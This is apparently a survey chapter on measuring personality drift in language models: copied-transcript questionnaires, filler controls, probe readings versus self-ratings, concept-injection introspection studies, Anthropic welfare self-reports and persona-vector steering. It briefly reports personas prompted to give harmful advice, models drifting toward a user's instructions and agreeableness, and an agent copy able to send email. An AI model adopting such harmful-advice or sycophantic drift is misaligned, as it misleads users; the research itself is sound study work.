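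Caching greatly reduces the computation this takes. Suppose the transcript is 4,500 tokens long by turn 15 and 9,000 by turn 30, and each question is 60 tokens long. Without caching, the model would process 50 × 4,500 + 50 × 9,000 = 675,000 tokens of transcript, plus 9,000 tokens of questions. If the transcript's keys and values are cached, the model processes the transcript once and then only the questions, for a total of 18,000 tokens. The cache is usable only if the copy matches the original exactly up to the question, so any instructions about the test must come after the transcript, not in the system prompt.

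The evaluator reverses the scores of the reverse-keyed items and averages the 50 answers at each checkpoint. The change from baseline is the average at turn 30 minus the average at the start. Some of that change may come from the transcript's length rather than its content. To estimate how much, the evaluator makes a second set of copies in which unrelated text of the same length replaces every message. This adds only 100 copies, because both sets share the same starting point.

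| | Start | Turn 15 | Turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the marriage conversation | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| After unrelated text of equal length | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Corrected change | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If y(t) is the score after the real conversation and f(t) is the score after the unrelated text, the corrected change is

D(t) = [y(t) − y(0)] − [f(t) − f(0)]

At turn 30 this is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The two starting scores are the same, so they cancel and D(t) = y(t) − f(t). The baseline is still useful for measuring how far the unrelated text moved the score.

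The evaluator can roughly estimate the error by calculating D separately for each wording. If the five results are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the standard error of their mean is about 0.07. But all 250 copies come from one conversation, so this figure doesn't show whether other emotional conversations would have the same effect. To find out, the evaluator would have to repeat the procedure with many conversations.

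### Fixed questions at successive turns

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. They then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed question, and had the model reply again. For the French instruction, they asked what the model does in London as a tourist, and a language detector calculated how likely the reply was to be in French. They wrote 100 system prompts, some of which gave the model a character to play, and scored all the replies with short programs.

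Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt as closely and began to follow its partner's. The model is old, and the result measures instruction-following rather than a trait. But this version of the design avoids some of the problems with inventories. The fixed question replaces an ordinary user message and doesn't ask the model to describe itself, so little about it suggests a test. Sending the same doubtful claim at different turns of the marriage conversation would work the same way.

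Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, adapted the method to simulated people who talk to a second model about everyday problems. Before each conversation, they asked the simulated person three questions, about the values behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. At set points in the conversation, they repeated the questions in separate calls that included the history so far. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and measured drift as

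drift = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(later answer))

Identical answers give 0, and larger values mean that the answers differ more in meaning.

This measure needs no trait scale or judge, but it doesn't show the direction of a change. If the first answer has the embedding (1, 0), later answers at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have a drift of 0.2, although they moved in opposite directions and one might be warmer and the other colder. The score can also rise when the model illustrates the same values with details from the conversation. Someone has to read the answers to find out what changed.

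Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of presenting the history. In the standard format, the message labels did not always match the simulated person's point of view. Relabelling each message as coming from itself or its partner reduced drift by 0.024 to 0.042 for GPT-4o-mini. The reductions for the other two models were smaller or less consistent. The labels had a much clearer effect on behaviour. Human readers found messages in which a speaker took on its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard format, depending on the models, and in none with the new labels. An evaluator who copies a transcript's words but changes the labels may therefore be testing the model in a different state.

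### Long coding sessions

Coding sessions can run far longer than these dialogues. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from 29 volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. For their main comparison, they took a session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, copied it at 12 points, and questioned 23 models from ten organisations.

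They wrote 25 questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and feelings about coding, such as "Are we friends?" and "Do you ever get tired?" Before each question, they added the same sentence telling the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. The main results use only the five questions about coding, such as which programming language is the model's favourite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from 0 to 3 without seeing what came before the question. A reply that disclaims personal preferences, as assistants often do, gets 3, and one that simply states a preference gets 0.

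As a control, Ding and colleagues replaced the session with meaningless filler text with the same character count and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the session, so a positive gap means the real session made the model sound less like a standard assistant.

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Among those tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. On factual questions, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models, so the session did not affect every kind of reply. Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no gap on the coding questions, and the researchers describe the reason as an open question. It may partly be that the model scored only 0.88 after the filler, so its score had less room to fall.

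The change was often quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session, and Sonnet 4.6 had the same gap by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, which the researchers tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. "Drift" suggests a gradual change, so it may be better to think of the model as adopting a different manner for a different kind of work.

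The size of the gap also depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the main judge's average across the 57 sessions was 0.17, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain. The judges agreed more on which models changed most. Among the models that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, the gap according to the main judge was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

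A separate test avoids judges altogether. The prompt asks for one bash command (an instruction for a computer's terminal) with no introduction and no formatting, and a program checks whether the reply complies. Most of the failures came from the four Anthropic models:

| Model | Judged drift gap | Fall in compliance, percentage points | Reply length after session ÷ after filler |
|---|---|---|---|
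| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 53 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 38 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 18 | 7.9 |

The compliance figures pool three sessions, and the lengths are medians for the main session. Haiku 4.5 had the largest judged gap and the largest fall in compliance, but its replies lengthened least. Opus 4.1 had no judged gap, yet its replies were almost eight times as long after the session as after the filler. Longer replies may have little to do with persona, because a model that has just read about a real project has file names and options to put into a command. Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect with formats that specified the exact output.

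The results for other companies' models are also limited because Claude wrote the main session. They show how those models respond when continuing another model's transcript, which may differ from how the models would change over a long session of their own.

Ding and colleagues also tested how strongly a short exchange can affect later answers. Between the session and the question, they inserted a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without preferences, followed by a formatting example, together about 78 tokens long. In a subset of ten sessions, Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. The score stayed near the maximum even when 50 to 120 other messages separated the reminder from the question. A similarly structured exchange about converting units, which did not mention the model's character, raised the average to 2.00. A questionnaire item left in a transcript is also a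 short exchange, so its effect on later answers could last just as long.

### Choosing the unrelated text

Filler text itself affects scores. In the 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 0.20 between the real session and filler, but 0.68 between the real session and an empty chat. The filler alone therefore seems to have lowered scores by almost 0.5. An evaluator who compared turn 30 only with an empty chat would have attributed that drop to the conversation.

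Subtracting the effect of filler still doesn't isolate the effect of one particular conversation. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the real session or substituted an unrelated one, scores shifted by about as much as with the original, so the shift came from reading real work of this kind rather than from the specific history. For the marriage conversation, a comparison with filler would measure the combined effect of all its meaningful content. To find out whether the emotional subject matters, the evaluator would need a control conversation of equal length about something neutral, such as planning a garden.

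*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a different control, replacing only the assistant's earlier replies with repeated neutral text of the same length. In the marriage conversation, this control would help show whether the assistant's warmth comes from the user's story or from its own earlier warm replies.

### Nonsensical questions

The question asked in the copy of the conversation can be unrelated to character, or even nonsensical. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Feng and Radmard, 2025) found that yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions contain information about the persona a model had been using. One such question is whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami.

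Radmard (2025) summarizes the experiments separately. The researchers used pairs of system prompts, one for a persona that gives harmful advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport, and one for a persona that gives good advice. The model first answered questions in that area, then the nonsensical ones. For each nonsensical question, the researchers recorded the log-odds, log(P(yes) / P(no)). The log-odds for a single question often distinguished the two personas fairly well.

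The researchers then selected the most revealing questions and put them, with their answers, into a new conversation with nothing else from the old one. For comparison, they also paired the same questions with random answers. In most cases, answers from the harmful persona made the model assign more probability to harmful advice. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* points out that the questions were the same in each version, so the difference had to come from the answers, each of which carries only one bit of information.

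This suggests that side-channel queries could use questions that aren't about character, such as one about teaspoons, because a model can hardly give a flattering answer to them. It also shows that answers can cause carry-over even when they don't describe character. The effect may be much smaller in practice, though, because the researchers chose the questions that best separated the personas and measured changes in the probabilities of prepared replies, which can detect influences too weak to notice in ordinary conversation.

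When the researchers removed the system prompt before asking the nonsensical questions, but left the persona's harmful advice in the transcript, the effect on Mistral Small 24B reversed, and the answers made harmful advice less probable in the new conversation. Radmard suggests that the model may have become defensive after reading bad advice with no explanation for it. An assistant that has drifted during a conversation also has no system prompt describing its new character, so using such questions to detect drift could give the wrong sign if the test was calibrated on prompted personas.

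### What a copied agent session can miss

For a chatbot without tools, the transcript and the system prompt contain everything that distinguishes one conversation from another. Agents also depend on things outside the transcript, which copying the list of messages does not duplicate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), Claude Code has a memory and can edit files, run commands, use a browser in which the user is logged in, connect to outside services and schedule its own future work.

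If the copy has no access to the original conversation's files, the model may answer differently because it can't look something up. If the copy shares files or memory with the original, the question can carry over into the user's session even though the original transcript never changes. For example, the agent might save a note that it rated itself as highly agreeable, then read the note later in the user's session.

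The simplest precaution is to disable tools and memory in the copy, which is usually enough for a question that needs only a one-word answer. It is better to block tool calls than to remove the tool descriptions from the prompt, because removing them would change the earlier text. A behavioural probe that requires the agent to do some work also needs a copy of the agent's working environment. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that copying only the files is insufficient because a running program may still have file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. *Planarian* (2026) therefore saves the running programs and the file system together. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that even complete snapshots do not cover outside services. For example, deleting the copy does not undo an email the agent sent from it.

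### Answers that the question creates

If a copy shares nothing with the original conversation, a question asked in the copy cannot affect the original. For example, the intention questionnaires that changed how often models gave in to a user could not have done so if they had been asked in a separate copy. But the model in the copy has still read the question before it answers, so its answer may not reflect anything that was there before the question.

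A guessing game illustrates the difficulty. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the dialogue and, in the copy, asked the model for the index of its chosen item. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, even though the software always picked the most likely token. Across all the models, almost every dialogue contained at least one change.

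Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden goals drift. Another explanation is that the model often hadn't made a hidden choice. It never had to write one down, so when asked for a digit in a copy of the conversation, it may have just produced one that fitted the dialogue so far. If it did this again at each turn, the digit could change. According to the abstract, the answers stayed consistent when the researchers put the chosen target into the context, which fits this explanation.

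Asking the model to rate its kindness from 1 to 5 has the same weakness, because the model has to produce a digit even if nothing in its earlier state corresponds to that digit. Martorell and Bianchi also found displacement in copies, so copying the conversation does not prevent it.

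## What a rating question does to the model's internal state

Martorell and Bianchi tested whether a rating describes the model as it was before the question. They compared ratings with readings of the activations from before and after the question, and the ratings agreed much better with the readings from after it.

### Four readings for each turn

The eight models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), Gemma (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion) and Qwen (7 billion). Each held 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. The researchers chose 40 of the topics to push the model towards one end of a scale, and the rest were everyday subjects. After every reply, they asked the model in a side-channel query to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9.

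For each state in each model, they also built a linear probe, a direction in activation space along which they could read the state's strength. To find the directions, they contrasted replies that the models wrote under opposite instructions. They then took readings at four positions, shown here for turn 3:

| | Before reply 3 | During reply 3 | New message | Before the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
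| Original conversation | Start | Prior | The user's fourth message | Next |
| Copy | Start | Prior | The rating question | Post |

Prior is an average over all the tokens of reply 3. The other three readings each come from a single token in the marker that opens a reply. At Next, the model is about to write reply 4, and at Post, it is about to write a digit.

Next is the right comparison for Post because the two differ only in the message that follows reply 3, which is the rating question at Post and whatever the user wrote at Next. The conversation up to that message is the same, and both measurements come from the same kind of token. Comparing Post with Prior would mix the effect of the question with two other differences, since Prior covers a whole reply and comes before any new message. Solomon's four-group design follows the same logic.

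### Agreement before and after the question

The table gives averages over the eight models. An association is how many standard deviations the rating rises when the reading rises by one standard deviation, after removing the average trend over the turns.

| | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 (points) | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
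| Change in reading at Prior, turn 1 to 10 (SD) | −0.63 | −0.51 | −0.33 | +0.64 |
| Association of rating with Prior | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Association of rating with Post | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Association of rating with Next | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shift from Next to Post, rating question (SD) | −2.8 | −5.3 | −1.1 | +3.0 |
| Shift from Next to Post, question about reply length (SD) | −2.9 | −5.2 | −1.4 | +2.7 |
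| Correlation of Start with Next | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Correlation of Post with Next | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Ratings of all four states rose over the ten turns, but the linear probe readings rose only for impulsivity. An evaluator who had only the ratings would have concluded that the models were becoming happier, more interested and more focused, while the readings for those three states fell. In an extreme case, Llama 8B's interest rating rose by 2.2 points while the reading fell by 0.6 standard deviations. Much of the change in the readings came between the first two turns, though, and after that the fall in focus was too small to distinguish from zero.

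Linear probe readings and ratings could trend in opposite directions and still agree from turn to turn, so the researchers removed the trends before calculating the associations. Before the rating question, the association was positive and statistically significant in 13 of 32 cases (four states in eight models), and the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings in those cases. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 cases, and the probe explained 13.6% of the variance in them. Both percentages are inflated because they include only the significant cases. Across all 32 cases, the probes explained 1.0% of the variance before the question and 8.4% after it.

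Start is a single token that comes before the question, and its associations with the rating (0.14, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02) are close to those at Prior. The difference between Prior and Post therefore doesn't come from averaging over many tokens at Prior and reading only one at Post.

The row for Next matters most for measuring a personality state, because such a state concerns the replies still to come. The rating was almost unrelated to the reading at the start of the model's next reply, which explained 0.5% of the variance in ratings across all 32 cases.

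Part of the problem could be timing, because the question asked how the model felt at that moment, while Prior covers the reply it had just written. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing that reply, but this raised the association with Prior by at most 0.05.

### Why an evaluator cannot subtract the shift

To measure displacement, the researchers used

displacement = (mean of Post − mean of Next) / SD of Next

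The median size of the shift over the 32 cases was 3.1 standard deviations. If the readings at Next followed a normal curve, only about one in a thousand would lie that far from the average in a given direction. Questions about the reply's length, its formality and the user's state moved the readings about as far, so the topic of the question hardly matters. The format is the more likely cause, because all the questions shared one template and asked for a digit.

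The average shift was fairly uniform across questions but differed between models. The rating question lowered the focus reading by 4.8 standard deviations in Llama 3B and raised it by 3.8 in Gemma 27B. If this were the only problem, an evaluator could measure the average shift separately for each model and subtract it.

The correlations in the last two rows of the table are a more serious difficulty. Post correlated with Next at 0.17 or less, but the two would correlate strongly if the question moved every conversation's reading by the same amount. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because Next also contains the effect of what the user wrote. But Start also follows a different user message, and comes a full turn earlier, and it still correlated with Next at 0.41 to 0.58. A reading from one turn earlier therefore predicted the undisturbed state better than a reading taken just after the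 question.

The conversation still had some effect on the model's internal state after the question. When the researchers compared different conversations at the same turn, the correlation between the rating and the reading at Post rose from 0.14 at turn 1 to 0.30 in turns 7 to 10. If the reading at Post depended only on the question, the correlation would not have changed with the length of the conversation.

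### Ratings of one state that follow another

A rating of focus should follow the linear probe for focus more closely than the one for wellbeing. The matching probe had the strongest association with the rating in only 9 of the 32 cases, and randomly reassigning the labels would give about 8. In Llama 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe's reading and 0.03 with the focus probe's reading, even though both readings came from the same token after the same question.

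Similarity between the linear probes explained only 3% to 11% of the variation in these mismatched associations, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The overlap seems to be in the ratings. Ratings of focus correlated at 0.42 with ratings of wellbeing and 0.44 with those of interest, while the corresponding probe readings before the question were almost unrelated (−0.05 and −0.02).

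The ratings were not very specific to the model either. Martorell and Bianchi had the model rate the assistant, in the third person, and the user at the same points in the conversations. The model's self-ratings had associations of 0.31 to 0.44 with its ratings of the assistant and 0.27 to 0.38 with its ratings of the user. For focus, the association with the user ratings was stronger. A model that chose a digit based on the general mood of the conversation, whatever the question, would produce roughly this pattern and would also score well on internal consistency.

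Larger models did better on some of these measures. With each doubling of size, displacement shrank by 0.28 standard deviations in the Llama family and 0.11 in Gemma, and ratings of different states became less alike. But the association with the reading before the question did not change with size in either family. On average, the ratings also did not become more specific to the right linear probe, although interest in Llama 8B was an exception, with an association of 0.88 at Post and 0.11 at Prior. These trends come from three Llama and four Gemma models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and are a weak basis for predictions about the much larger models that most people use.

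### Objections to the readings

Post is the most doubtful of the four readings. It comes from the same computation that produces the digit, so the linear probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. The agreement between the rating and Post could therefore be partly automatic, which weakens the idea that the rating describes a state the question brought about. This problem doesn't affect the weak associations with Prior and Next, which are the ones an evaluator needs.

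The size of the displacement is similarly doubtful. The researchers trained the linear probes on ordinary replies, and the token just before a bare digit may be so unlike the tokens in those replies that the reading loses its usual meaning. If a model's interest reading falls by five standard deviations after a question about reply length, the model has probably not become bored. A useful control would be a question that invites a one-word answer without asking for a rating. If that moved the readings as far, most of the displacement would come from the short answer rather than the request for a rating.

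Could the readings at Prior be too noisy to correlate with anything? Start and Prior allow a rough check, because both concern the same reply. For wellbeing, their median correlation across models was 0.45. Taking that as the reliability of a reading, the usual correction for noise divides the observed association by the square root of the reliability:

0.11 / √0.45 ≈ 0.16

That would still be less than 3% of the variance, so noise in the linear probe can explain only a small part of the weakness.

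Alternatively, the linear probes may capture the feeling a reply expresses rather than a state separate from the text. This matters little for measuring a personality state, which is defined by how the replies read. Martorell and Bianchi make the related point that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't even follow the feeling expressed in the previous reply.

The result also may not hold in other settings. The researchers compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each, which may have affected both the ratings and the probe readings. They used only one wording for each state and did not let the models reason before answering. All the conversations were in English and only ten turns long. Wellbeing and interest are not Big Five traits, so a rating of agreeableness might follow its linear probe better. The displacement is more likely to carry over, because questions on unrelated subjects all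 produced it.

An earlier version of the same paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion, which is some reason for caution. In Llama 8B, the ratings of wellbeing and interest had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 with the readings from the previous turn, and the researchers described this as introspection close to the ceiling. In the October 2026 version, the same associations are 0.07 and 0.11. Removing the trends over the turns may explain some of the drop, but the readings also changed: this model's wellbeing reading rose during the conversations in the earlier version and fell during those in the later one. The later version deserves more weight because it covers more models and has much better controls. Still, a result that can change this much depends heavily on how the researchers built the linear probes and ran the conversations.

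### Moving the state to see whether the rating follows

Unlike correlations, steering can show whether an internal state influences a rating, because it adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and leaves the text unchanged. Martorell and Bianchi steered each model towards the high and low ends of each state during the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases, and in the opposite direction in two. Ratings at the two ends differed by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other states.

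This counts as introspection if the definition requires only a causal link between a state and a report of it. But adding almost any direction can disturb a model, so the researchers repeated the test in two models with 20 random directions of the same strength. In Llama 3B, the linear probe's direction moved the rating more than any of the random ones did for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for wellbeing. In Llama 1B, it did so only for wellbeing. The effect was therefore specific to the probe's direction in about half of the cases they checked.

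They also steered Llama 3B at only some positions. The table shows the resulting difference in the rating, in points:

| | Whole conversation, question and answer | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering the model before the question barely changed any rating except focus, even though the model could still attend to the keys and values of those earlier tokens, which steering also changes. Steering only the last reply had almost no effect on any of the four ratings, although it moved the readings over that reply by 9 to 16 times their usual standard deviation. In this model, at least, the rating depends mostly on the activations during the question and answer. This explains how a rating can respond to steering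 and still be a poor measure of the state before the question.

### Models that notice an injected concept

The best-known evidence that models have some access to their own activations comes from much larger ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. They reported it before the injection had affected their replies in a way that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey also found that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and tell them apart from the text they had read. A model would need a similar ability to rate the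 state it was in before a question.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. To get a direction for a concept such as bread, they subtracted the activations for neutral prompts from those for prompts about bread. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer while the model answered. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Llama reported an injection in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in any trial without one.

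When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. A correct name comes later, because the injection is still active while the model writes and makes the concept's name more likely.

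Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers put the concept's name into the transcript as an earlier reply from the model, which improved naming more than detection at every layer. In the other, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, and Qwen named the concept far less often.

Some of the detection may be a tendency to answer yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections in itself more often, the injection led it to say it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald still think some real detection remains, because at such layers Qwen said yes more often when asked about an injection in itself than when asked about hands or, absurdly, about injecting thoughts into a cow.

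If they are right, models can have a form of introspection that is of little use for rating traits. To score its own kindness from 1 to 5, a model needs to detect which state it is in and how strong that state is, and a general signal that something is odd isn't enough for either. Such a signal might not even appear during gradual drift, because an assistant that has grown more agreeable over thirty turns has activations that fit its transcript, unlike one disturbed by a sudden, artificial injection.

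Some evidence suggests that models can detect more than this. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model usually denied the injection, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of it, which weakened in the last layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which one was injected with the document and 0.61 without it, out of the about 3.2 bits needed for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald object that the method does not clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it.

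The jump from 0.3% to 39.9% is both promising and a problem for evaluators. The internal signal was present in both cases, and a change in the prompt determined whether the model reported it. Two evaluators using different prompts could therefore get very different self-reports from a model in the same state.

Models may also have information about their own behaviour that an outsider cannot easily learn. Binder and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's. The first predicted more accurately, which suggests it used information the second lacked. It had this advantage only on simple tasks, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) points out that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of using such information. Without that training, they predicted themselves no better than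 a baseline. An assistant in an ordinary conversation has usually had no such training.

### Self-ratings in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new Claude model. Its 2026 cards include a section on model welfare, which considers whether the model might have experiences that matter morally. For this section, the company interviews the model about its circumstances, has it rate its own sentiment, and applies linear probes for emotions such as joy and fear to its activations. The interviews are about the model's situation rather than its personality, but they are among the few comparisons of self-ratings and activations in a leading commercial model.

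Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. According to Martorell and Bianchi, its correlations between self-rated sentiment and the linear probes were moderate at most, and the readings were taken only after the question. The readings therefore correspond to Post, the position where agreement is easiest to get. In the smaller open models, the rating explained by far the most variance at Post and almost none at Prior, so a moderate correlation at Post doesn't show whether Claude's ratings reflect its state before the interviewer asked.

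The linear probes indicated more joy and tranquillity and less sadness and fear when the prompt introduced the interview as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team. The model may have been responding to the friendly opening or, like Orne's subjects, to a cue about the kind of answer the interviewer wanted. In either case, the reading after the question partly reflects who seems to be asking.

Anthropic had already combined interviews with linear probes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 5*, an online summary of the welfare chapter in that model's system card, lists signs that the model's self-reports had become more reliable. One is a correlation between its stated preferences and its internal emotion representations. Stating a preference differs from giving a rating and may be easier to do accurately, because a model can work out which task it would choose without assessing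 its mood.

Later cards describe self-ratings that change little from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had a stable and mildly positive view of its circumstances, and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment was in line with other recent models. This consistency is evidence that the ratings are reliable, but it is weak evidence that they are valid, because we would expect the same result if similar training had taught each model the same answer.

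The models themselves raise this possibility. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. *Claude Opus 5: Model Welfare*, a commentary on the Opus 5 system card, reports that in 97% of cases Opus 5 said its reports were unreliable because it cannot introspect, and in 74% it added that training might explain its positive answers. These statements are also self-reports, and training could equally have produced them.

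## Reading personality from activations

An evaluator who can record a model's activations can measure its personality without asking it anything. The model computes activations anyway as it writes each reply, and saving them adds no text to the conversation, so the measurement causes neither carry-over nor displacement. But activations are hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the activation vector for one token at one layer has 3,584 entries, none of them labelled with a trait such as agreeableness. The evaluator has to find a direction in this space that varies with the trait.

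### How to build a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), working with traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure and apply it to models at different stages of training. It has five steps:

1. Write instructions that ask for the trait, and others that ask for its opposite.
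2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another model score every reply, and discard those that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, then over all the replies of the same kind.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, the persona vector is

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

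where h⁺ stands for the activations from replies that show the trait and h⁻ for those from replies that show its opposite.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used this method to build a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5 7B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as giving to charity or helping a coworker, and Qwen answered each one under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of replies only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They took the activations from layer 20 of 28.

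The filter in step 3 matters because models don't always follow the instructions. If a model told to be cruel often refuses, its refusals enter the "cruel" average, and the vector partly represents refusal. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had this problem with negative traits in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, so they named a fictional character as well as the trait, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning".

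The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of replies have in common, such as the questions. Anything else that differs between them stays in the vector along with the trait. If the altruistic replies are longer, for instance, the vector will point partly towards long replies.

### Projection, with an example in two dimensions

To score a new reply, the evaluator averages its activations over its tokens and projects the result onto the persona vector:

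s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Here a is the reply's average activation. The dot product a · v multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score s is how far a extends in the direction of v. Some researchers leave out the division by ‖v‖, which changes the units but not the order of the scores.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Agreeable replies average (4, 5) and disagreeable ones (1, 1), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A reply at turn 10 with the activation (2, 4) scores (2 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 4.4. A reply at turn 30 with the activation (4, 4) scores (4 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 5.6, which is 1.2 higher. The average agreeable reply scores 6.4 and the average disagreeable one 1.4.

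A reply with the activation (6, 1) would also score 4.4, although it is far from (2, 4), because the projection ignores every difference at right angles to v. In a real model, those differences span thousands of dimensions. Ignoring them is useful when they describe the subject of the conversation, but it also means two quite different states can produce the same reading.

A projection of 4.4 is hard to interpret without a scale. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) converts projections into trait scores by interpolation. A judge model scores the replies written under the two opposite instructions, and a neutral reply's score is set by where it lies between them in activation space. In the example, 4.4 is 60% of the way from 1.4 to 6.4. If the judge gave the disagreeable replies 20 out of 100 and the agreeable ones 90, the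 neutral reply would get 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62.

Ma and colleagues tested this on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, changing the wording ten times. For extraversion in Qwen2.5 7B, scores from activations had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for a judge's ratings of open answers. The advantage almost disappeared for agreeableness, where the judge's ratings were just as steady. These standard deviations measure reliability. The methods also gave different levels for the same trait, with Qwen's extraversion at 67 on the longer questionnaire and 43 from activations. The study doesn't show which score was closer to how the model behaves. Nearly all of its tests used a single turn.

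### What steering can confirm

A direction might correlate with a trait without influencing it, and we can use steering to check. If v influences altruism, steering the model along v should make it more generous.

Sun and Zhang tested steering with games from economics. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The word "utility" also became less common in its reasoning, and "kind" became more common.

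Steering away from altruism worked less well. Beyond a certain strength, it made the model offer more money instead of less. The unsteered readings had a similar asymmetry. Altruistic instructions raised the projection, but selfish instructions left it much the same as with no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction, or that the model is already self-interested by default. Either way, an evaluator who used this vector in the marriage conversation might notice the assistant growing warmer but not colder.

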